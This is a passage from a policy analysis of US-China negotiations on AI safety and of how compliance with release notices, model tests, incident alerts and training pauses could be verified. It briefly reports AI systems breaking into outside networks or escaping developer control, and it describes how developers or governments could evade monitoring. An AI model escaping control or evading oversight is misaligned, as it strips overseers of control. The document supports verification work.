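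They think China wants arms control for AI because it is behind, while McGuire thinks it resists arms control for the same reason. McGuire's account fits the record better. China often proposes global rules and institutions, but its 2025 white paper on arms control avoids commitments on transparency and on limits to its nuclear forces, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*. If China were planning to trap the United States in a mutual cap, it would presumably have offered one.

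### The Chinese suspicion of containment

Among the Chinese voices in this debate, only Xi, the ministries and the ambassadors speak for the government. State media show which arguments the authorities are willing to spread, but their editorials don't commit the government to anything. University experts may advise officials, and they often take stronger positions for or against an agreement than officials can.

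Chinese officials have been fairly restrained in public. Xi said in July that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far or place one country's security above that of others (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Ambassador Xie Feng called competition in AI "only natural" but warned against an "iron curtain" and "technological enclosure", CGTN reported in May. According to CGTN, he had asked in April for clearly defined boundaries to national security, so that trade and technological cooperation could return to normal.

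In September, Amodei called for a slower pace and for keeping chip restrictions on China. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

State media were blunter. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Thorbecke writes that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In June, on the Global Times' Chinese site, the commentator Chen Jing had suggested a commercial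 motive for Anthropic's call for slower development, which came three days after the company filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion. Chen considered recursive self-improvement speculative and remote, and talk of losing control a marketing habit of Western AI companies.

The suspicion draws on an older argument that a freeze preserves whatever ranking exists on the day it begins, so the country in second place gives up its chance to catch up. China has applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Carnegie Endowment counted about 3,800 active American warheads against perhaps fewer than 300 operational Chinese ones. China might have accepted parity, but the United States would not, and China categorically refused to join a treaty that limited its forces.

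Inspection is also riskier for the country that is behind. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China, according to Anthropic. An inspector counting the chips in a Chinese data centre could collect evidence for similar prosecutions. China would therefore have a good reason to keep inspectors out even if it were keeping its promises about AI.

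### Chip controls and the dialogue

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's security centre, describes a cycle of retaliation over the summer that began in July, when the release of Kimi K3 prompted American accusations of distillation. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Ten weeks later, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip controls.

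Xiao also criticises her own government for asking for technical talks without publishing a clear agenda for them. As a result, American officials have shaped much of what the talks are expected to cover. If China fears American rules, it could reduce that risk by proposing some of its own.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University, calls chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Its example is Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not the company's best. The US government reportedly approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. It also required a share of the revenue and routed the chips through the United States for testing, which led to Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said China had chosen not to buy because it wanted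 to develop its own chips, while the Fudan researchers blamed the American conditions. Each government could therefore cite the stalled sale as evidence of the other's bad faith.

American experts disagree about what to do with the chip controls. Domino Theory, an online magazine, quotes the consultant Paul Triolo's warning that "sharper competitive denial" will make technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He told The Wire China that he supported them in 2023 because they seemed likely to create a large American lead, but that he now thinks they have failed. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) supports the dialogue but rejects any such trade, as McGuire does. One weakness of the trade is that China would keep the chips if it later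 stopped honouring its safety promises.

### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose. English-speaking researchers usually use *safety* to mean preventing a system from causing harm by accident or by pursuing the wrong goal, and *security* to mean protection against an attacker or a rival. Politicians mix the two meanings in English too, as Bessent does when he treats the American lead as a safety measure.

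| Word | What Americans often mean | What Chinese speakers often mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | tests for dangerous abilities, and keeping models from criminals and terrorists | the same dangers, and also forbidden political content |
| Security | a lead over China, and protection of American chips and models | freedom from foreign surveillance, backdoors and supply cuts |
| Control | a human who can overrule the system | the same, and also a supply chain that no foreign government can interrupt |

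Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows how much the meanings can differ. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that the tool could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) presented this as a serious *anquan* problem and contrasted it with Anthropic's belief that it was saving humanity. An American safety researcher would probably call it a privacy complaint, but a Chinese official would see an American company collecting data on Chinese programmers as a security threat.

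Control also has two meanings. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, according to Xiao. The Fudan researchers mean control over supply when they write that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers "uncontrollable". In that sense, a model fully under human control would still be uncontrollable if it ran on chips that Washington could withhold.

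Suppose the two governments promised to keep frontier AI "secure and controllable". The United States could test its models for hacking ability, keep humans in charge of military decisions, and say it had kept its word. China could reply that the latest chip restrictions had broken the promise. American officials might ask for the results of Chinese tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, and receive the results of content checks instead. The two sides could quarrel like this without either of them lying. A promise to report, within 48 hours of discovery, any AI agent that leaves its developer's control leaves far less room for such a quarrel, because it specifies an event and a deadline.

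The two countries' terms do overlap in meaning. In September TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that AI had shown a trend towards recursive self-improvement and that its development might exceed human control. It also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). American safety researchers worry about the same dangers. Experts meeting unofficially have clarified some of the terms, including in a dialogue between Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution that began in 2019.

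### Whether a wider lead would bring an agreement

The lead-first strategy needs a wide lead, and the United States may not have one. McGuire's estimate of eight months is at the high end of those made this spring. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The Fudan researchers cite a Stanford University finding that in March the best American model scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. These figures measure different things, and users could like two models equally well even if one was much better at breaking into networks, but none of them indicates a lead close to 18 months.

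Asia Society points out that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. The gap might have closed sooner without them, so a CGTN commentator went too far in concluding that they had failed. The commentator argued that developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The controls probably do slow China down. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint, and one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips abroad and distillation for the narrow gap, and thinks tighter enforcement would widen it. The November restrictions on overseas data centres partly test that claim, but it is too early to see a result.

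Even a wide lead might not make China more willing to sign. In 2020 the United States had roughly 13 times as many nuclear warheads as China, and China still refused limits. China gave little at Geneva in 2024, when the American lead in AI was probably wider. It agreed to an incident channel in September 2026, two months after Kimi K3 had shaken American confidence. These meetings don't support Bessent's claim that China talks because it is behind, though two meetings prove little, and AI had become much more dangerous between them. McGuire's own account of Chinese military thinking also weakens the case for his plan. Strategists who believe that arms control protects the stronger power would have more reason to believe it if the United States pulled further ahead.

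The claim that a lead over China makes American companies more careful has a similar problem. Thorbecke argues that the strongest pressure on these companies comes from one another, and a wider lead would not remove that pressure. OpenAI paused training in August and September, when Chinese models were close behind, so a company evidently does not need a long lead to pause briefly.

The critics have stronger evidence when they doubt Chinese companies' safety practices. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluations, and none published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A later count by the research group Concordia AI, cited by Thorbecke, found that 5 of 10 leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release over the past year. The two counts cover different groups of companies, so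 they do not establish an improvement. Chinese safety research is more advanced than company practice. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Thorbecke reports that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

McGuire and others also point to China's record of broken commitments, including its 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. That record is a strong argument against limits that nobody can check, but it matters much less for incident alerts, where cheating does little harm.

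### Whether safety is a pretext

Chinese critics can point to published statements by some Americans who want to combine safety with containment. Anthropic prefers a future in which democracies use their lead to set the rules for AI. McGuire calls his policy "maximum pressure". As the Fudan researchers note, Bessent said in May that the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into its models and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who had read these statements and was then asked to slow down would be right to ask who would benefit.

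But the charge that the United States only wants to contain China does not fit everything it has done. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, likened the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Cold War tactics. But that order affected America's allies as well as China, and it lasted less than three weeks. The United States also approved H200 sales to Chinese companies, which a government bent only on containment would not have done. The incident channel would not limit Chinese technology either.

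Chen's argument that the danger is an American marketing story has become less convincing since he made it. The Hugging Face break-in came the month after he dismissed talk of losing control, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it, according to Xiao. Parts of the Chinese state have also come to believe in the danger. After the break-in, TC260 described recursive self-improvement as a trend that AI had already shown. China's minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, Castillo and Chan report.

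The suspicion is therefore reasonable when an American proposes a slowdown and tighter chip controls together, as Amodei did. It is a much weaker objection to sharing warnings of accidents, because Chinese institutions fear accidents for their own reasons.

### Small measures that both camps would accept

Most of the critics would still accept some kind of agreement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for reciprocity, and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to aisafetychina. Her colleague Jiang Tianjiao says Beijing blames growing threats to security on the unilateralism of certain countries rather than on emerging technologies themselves. But Jiang (2026) also warns in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that flaws in frontier models could escalate a conflict,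 and recommends new hotlines and a mutual commitment not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems.

| Critic | Would accept | Objects to |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | talks confined to safety | bargaining over chip controls |
| Anthropic | dialogue with Chinese safety experts, when possible | looser chip controls |
| Beall | a joint sentence on shared risks, and a named official on each side | broad cooperation |
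| Dodge and Hochberg | nothing jointly | any limit by treaty |
| Xiao | emergency contacts, incident notices, comparison of testing methods | new restrictions just before talks |
| Cai | mutual incident reports and exchange of testing methods | rules defined by one side |
| Jiang | hotlines, and exchange of safety practices that are not secret | attacks on AI in nuclear command systems |

A point of contact for incidents and an exchange of testing methods would satisfy nearly everyone here except Dodge and Hochberg. Singer would limit the exchange so that neither side explains how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data or shares specialised knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Chinese experts would probably not object to these limits, since they are just as wary of disclosure. Tsinghua CISS expects transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities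 to remain difficult in the near term.

The timing of chip controls is harder to settle. McGuire wants them to tighten while the talks go on, and Xiao wants no new restrictions just before a meeting. The United States could satisfy both by keeping its current controls and not announcing new ones right before a meeting, which would delay them by a few weeks at most.

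## How compliance with each measure could be checked

Critics who expect the other side to cheat would worry less about promises they could check for themselves. Some measures would require a government to see much more than others. Anyone can see when a model goes on sale, but checking a pause would require evidence that nobody in a large country is secretly training one.

### Release notices

Checking compliance with an advance notice rule requires only the date the notice arrived and the date the model went on sale. If the agreed period is 14 days and the notice arrives nine days before the model goes on sale, the sender has broken the rule.

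Agreeing on what counts as a release is harder. A company might supply a model to selected partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or replace the model behind an existing product without changing the product's name. The governments would have to decide whether either event requires a notice. If a powerful model appeared without a notice, the other government's testers could try it as customers and judge whether it exceeded the agreed capability level.

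### Whether the tested model is the released one

A pre-release test is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. For an open-weight model, the simplest check is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program computes from the model's files. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. The developer would give both governments the fingerprint before testing began, and after publication anyone could download the files and compute it again. The developer would have to finalize the files first, because storing the same parameters less precisely to save memory also changes the fingerprint, even if the model behaves almost identically.

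A matching fingerprint shows that the developer published the files it promised, but not that those files produced the answers foreign testers received through an API. Once the parameters are public, the testers can check this too, using a method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). They use the published model to generate perhaps 100 new answers to each of their old questions, then rank the recorded answer among them by the probability the model assigns to each. If the same model produced the recorded answers, every rank should be about equally common across the questions, so if the recorded answers cluster at one end, another model probably produced them.

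This method does not work for a closed model, because the foreign testers never get a copy to run. They can still compare answers collected during the test with answers collected after the launch. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which measures how similar the texts are, character by character. In simplified form, with *S* as the average similarity between two sets of answers, the testers calculate:

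*D* = *S*(before, before) + *S*(after, after) − 2 × *S*(before, after)

If the model has not changed, answers from before the launch should be as similar to answers from after it as answers within each set are to one another, and *D* should be close to zero. A *D* well above what chance would produce suggests that the model has changed.

A dishonest developer could send only some requests to a different model. As a rough rule, halving the share of requests affected quadruples the number of answers needed to detect the substitution. If 500 answers would expose a complete substitution, exposing one that affects a tenth of requests would take about 50,000, which is all the queries allowed under the cap suggested earlier.

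Honest developers can also fail the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs without any change to its parameters, and notes that some methods of identifying a model can be fooled. *KBF* (2026) allows for ordinary variation by first measuring how much the genuine service's own outputs vary. Even so, a developer may have added a safeguard since the test, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so it should be asked to explain a mismatch before it is accused of a violation.

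Secure hardware could eventually make compliance checks more reliable. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove such facts to an outsider without revealing the model's parameters. American and British researchers propose something similar, so this is a promising subject for joint work.

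### Incident alerts and the meaning of silence

If no reports come through an incident channel for a year, there may have been no incidents, the other government may have hidden one, or a developer may not have noticed one. The receiving government usually cannot tell which.

Suppose American officials think it as likely as not that China would hide a serious incident. If the chance of at least one in a year is only 10%, a year without an alert should raise their suspicion from 50% to about 53%. If the chance is 80%, it should raise it to about 83%. Officials can therefore interpret silence only if they know roughly how often serious incidents happen in the other country, and they mostly learn that from alerts.

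Evidence can sometimes also come from the victim of a break-in. Besides this summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes one by a Meta system during testing. An outside victim may go public even if the developer would rather not, and the other government can then check whether it received an alert in time. If an escape stays inside the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to reveal it.

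Domestic law can make it somewhat more credible that a government has sent no alert because it knows of no incident. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations. The two governments could also exchange signed statements every three months on whether they knew of any reportable incident. To hide one, an official would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than not sending an alert.

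### What a pause would have to prove

Verifying a pause mainly means confirming that something has not happened. Two long studies examine how governments could do this. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules on AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They interviewed 18 experts to check their analysis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods that the United States and China could use to check on each other, assuming that either country might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

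Suppose China declares that a data centre with 10,000 chips spent the month answering customers' questions. American inspectors would want to check that the chips did that work, that the agreement allowed it, that they did nothing else, and that China had no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues divide verification into roughly these four tasks. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst, so excellent cameras in known data centres would not make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

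They propose six layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that read the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure such things as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Each layer, if fully developed, could address all four tasks by itself. With several in use, a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

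### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which they think may be too easy to hide. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would visit to count them and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits would make it difficult to move chips out between visits.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few factories make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. For existing chips, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work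 to trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large data centres because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A building with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. It might cover only 2,000 square metres, and few commercial buildings of that size have cooling towers. In one trial, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

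How useful this is depends on the training limit. The times below are rough estimates that assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The lower limit comes from the draft treaty's ban, and the higher one from SB 53 and China's draft export controls.

| H100-equivalents | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
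| 100 | a container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | a very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1 month |

Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year would require a site large enough for satellites to notice. But a cluster too small for satellites to pick out could finish a run at the treaty's limit in a month, so checking compliance with the treaty would depend on counting chips.

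A government that deliberately hid a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records could help, but obtaining them requires the power company's cooperation, and cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw a steady load. However, the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

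### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors can most easily verify that a chip is doing nothing, because it draws no power. But most proposals for a pause would leave today's models running, so inspectors would have to tell whether chips are serving customers or training a new model.

One approach is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's parameters, whereas a chip answering a question in text sends out only words. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspections and cameras could confirm the wiring without revealing anyone's code. However, the slow connections might also block permitted services that produce images or video.

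Power meters and similar sensors are less intrusive but easier to fool. A developer willing to lose, say, 20% of its speed could make training look like ordinary service. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then watching for departures from that pattern.

Another method is to re-run part of the declared work. A developer would save its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model during training. Verifiers would choose some stretches of training at random, repeat them in a data centre that both governments trusted, and compare each result with the next snapshot. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, checking 300 stretches would probably expose a developer who had falsified 1% of all stretches. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to pass such checks, and list this among the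 problems that still need research.

Verifiers must then add up the work they have confirmed and see how much computing time is unaccounted for. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 1% of a year's computing time allows about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so verifiers who had accounted for 99% of that time could still have missed a run over the draft treaty's limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take up about 80% of the year and would be much harder to miss.

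Devices could do some of this checking continuously. Features inside the chips would reveal the most, but China would have to trust that American chip designers had not added a way to spy on it, and the dispute over the H200 suggests that China would not. External devices suit the two countries better because each side could inspect the design, and engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use.

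### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Someone who knows about a secret training project may report it. Suppose 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. American officials would therefore have good reason to doubt that whistleblowing would work as well in China as in the United States.

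Rewards and protection could make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though China would probably regard that as recruiting spies.

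Inspectors could interview staff at the sites they visit, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Asking several employees separately about the same month's work may expose contradictions, but some people lie convincingly. National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but that evidence is harder to use in a dispute because publishing it may reveal how they got it.

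### What could be ready, and when

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long many of these methods would take to prepare. The table combines their estimates with the assessment by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | little | depend on loyalty, fear and skill at lying |
| Chip register and physical counts | less than a year | inspectors need access to data centres |
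| Satellite images | less than a year | small sites look like other buildings |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | minor changes to existing technology | new training methods might get round them |
| Secure processor beside each chip | 1–2 years, then about a year to produce and fit | each side must trust the device |
| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years | a stolen key lets another chip pose as the original |
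| New chips with stronger built-in security | 3–5 years | existing chips lack it |
| Re-running declared work | no firm date | needs a data centre that both sides trust |

These periods start when a serious effort begins, and the work done since 2024 has been modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the hardware methods best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that the methods already in use are of limited help.

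Engineers have begun to build verification equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with devices that read the network traffic. A single rack is still far from a working system for two countries. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Such attacks are the best way to find out which devices can be trusted.

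Chinese and Western researchers are also working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) sets out approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and calls for more research and testing that both countries could trust. The American think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures, which they could do without first agreeing to a pause.

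### How inspectors could check a model without seeing it

AI companies guard their models and training methods closely, and a government might treat them as military secrets. Both studies therefore look for ways to answer questions about a model without handing over the model itself.

Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips, is the most developed way to test a model while keeping both the model and the test secret. The developer supplies the model and the verifier supplies the test, both encrypted, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. The program releases only the result. A pass-or-fail result contains one bit of information, while a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 16 trillion bits.

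Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions, and the most likely attackers are the American and Chinese intelligence services, which are among the most capable in the world.

Checks would rely less on any one chip if both governments guarded a small data centre that took in encrypted records and returned a short verdict on compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes combining such a centre with verification hardware in ordinary data centres. It concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

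### Whether a pause could be verified today

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, work logs and code and to question employees. Most companies already record much of this information, so the inspectors would need little new equipment. Sceptics say that governments would reject any inspection that exposed their secrets, and that the technology to protect those secrets isn't ready. Choussat and Khoja agree that the technology isn't ready but don't think this rules out inspections.

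This would probably catch a large prohibited run at a known company, since such a run occupies thousands of chips and leaves many records. But it would also expose very sensitive information. Choussat and Khoja argue that spies can steal much of this information anyway, but spies get only part of it and cannot ask the staff to explain the rest. A Chinese inspector reading Anthropic's internal messages this autumn might have learned about the cryptographic weaknesses before the US government had warned anyone. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to that kind of access.

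The other option is to shut the data centres down. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably require a shutdown, checked by inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres restart. David is not an expert, but Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. A shutdown would cut off the customers whom most advocates of a pause promise to protect.

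Inspectors could verify a pause at known sites now if governments gave up either their companies' secrets or the use of their data centres, so the claim that a pause cannot be verified is too strong. Inspectors cannot yet verify a pause that preserves both, and nobody can guarantee that there are no hidden sites. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) sets a more reasonable standard, that cheating should be likely enough to be discovered, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement makes sense.

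### Smaller runs, distributed training and better algorithms

Even a verification system that worked today would become less effective over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in a little over four. Satellites can now identify a site with 10,000 chips by its cooling equipment, but 100 chips would fit in a shipping container.

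Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more laboratories and ordinary businesses under inspection. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, which suits a pause of a few years much better than one lasting decades.

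Distributed training adds to the problem by spreading one run over many places. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, in the largest collaborative run of its kind so far. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that the technique could let developers evade rules that apply only to large clusters. It recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, financial investigation, and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

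Research on algorithms is the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to detect.

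Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, including resident auditors, like those at American nuclear power stations, and AI tools that read a company's code and disclose nothing except possible violations. Many of these mechanisms depend on there being few people who can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands. As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors will have to monitor software that a company can copy in minutes and that won't report violations as an employee might.

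### Checking a slower pace

The proposals for slowing development without stopping it differ just as much in how easily they could be checked. A limit on new data centres would be fairly easy to check, because a one-gigawatt site takes a long time to build and is 100 times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be much harder to check. The other government would have to know when a company finished training a model and whether its researchers then used it to improve the next one, and satellites can't detect either. According to Amodo, its tools might one day prove that particular chips are running one specific, approved model. Until then, the check would depend on company records and on evaluators whom both governments trusted.

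### The measures compared

| Measure | What the other side must observe | Intrusiveness | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notice | dates of the notice and the launch | almost none | now | models used only internally |
| Test of an open-weight model | fingerprint of the published files, and answers that match the model | low | now | copies that others alter later |
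| Test of a closed model | answers from before and after the launch | low | now, with stronger proof later | a substitute used for a few requests |
| Incident alert | incidents that emerge by another route | low | now, but weak | accidents that stay inside a company |
| Limit on new data centres | construction, power and cooling | low | now, for large sites | many small sites |
| Waiting period before internal use | which models a company's researchers use | high | inspectors now, devices in early pilots | use by a small team |
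| Pause in large training runs | the location and use of nearly all advanced AI chips | very high | inspection or shutdown now, devices in several years | hidden or distributed clusters |
| Limits on research | the work of researchers and their AI systems | extreme | interviews and auditors now, other tools later | small experiments |

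## Why a pause is harder to secure than notice or testing

Better inspection makes cheating riskier, but it does not make a government want an agreement. A government will sign and keep an agreement only if that serves it better than refusing or cheating. This condition is much harder to meet for a pause than for advance notice, because a government could gain much more by cheating on a pause.

### A simple model of cheating

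Suppose two governments have made an agreement, and score having no agreement as zero. If both comply, each gains *V*. A government that cheats gains *G* if it goes unseen, but loses *S* if the other side catches it in time to respond. The chance of being caught in time is *d*.

On average, cheating brings (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*, while complying brings *V*. Complying therefore pays if

*d* ≥ (*G* − *V*)/(*G* + *S*)

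Each government must also decide whether to join at all. If the other side cheats unseen with probability *q*, and that costs the honest side *L*, joining brings (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*. It pays if

*q* ≤ *V*/(*V* + *L*)

The values in this table are invented, and only the contrast between the rows matters.

| Measure | *V* | *G* | *S* | *L* | Lowest *d* at which complying pays | Highest *q* at which joining pays |
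|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notice | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Pre-release test | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pause | 10 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Here, a pause that both sides keep is worth five times as much as a notice. But a government should refuse the pause if it sees even a one-in-ten chance that the other side will cheat undetected. It could accept the notice even from a rival it expected to cheat more than half the time. Pre-release testing falls in between, since a dishonest tester could copy part of a model and a dishonest developer could submit the wrong one.

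A pause remains harder to secure even if the numbers change a lot. If cheating on a pause gained 50 instead of 100, the other side would still need a 57% chance of catching it. Notices are also repeated with every release, so a government that discovers a missing one can withhold its own next time. A secret training run might give the cheating side such a large lead that the other side would have no later chance to respond.

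### If both governments fear a catastrophe

The values for the pause leave out the risk of catastrophe, which is the main reason its advocates want one. Suppose each government expects to lose *K* in a catastrophe, and puts the chance of one at 30% if both countries race, 25% if one develops AI in secret while the other pauses, and 5% if both comply. Compared with racing, mutual compliance is then worth an extra 0.25*K* to each government. If only one cheats, the lower risk adds just 0.05*K* to its gain and reduces the other's loss by the same amount.

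| Cost of catastrophe (*K*) | *V* | *G* | *L* | Lowest *d* | Highest *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 60 | 110 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 135 | 125 | 75 | 0 | 0.64 |

Once *K* passes 450, complying beats cheating even without monitoring. Verification would still be useful, because each government would want evidence that the other also feared a catastrophe. If only the United States did, China would be as tempted to cheat as before, and American officials would have good reason to stay out of a pause.

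The prospects for a pause also depend on what the governments think causes the danger, and are best if they believe AI is dangerous whoever develops it. Suppose instead that they blame haste, and believe that one country developing AI alone would run a risk of only 10%. With *K* at 500, the gain from cheating rises to 200, well above the 135 from compliance, so deterrence again needs a 30% chance of detection. The victim's loss also falls to zero, so it would do no better by restarting its own programme than by letting the cheat win, and a threat to restart would not deter cheating.

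### Why a pause gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this problem, in which two countries decide whether to pay for monitoring, whether to comply, and whether to restart if monitoring exposes a cheat. Monitors have to find a secret programme before it catches up with the rival that stopped. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to learn from them as the gap closes.

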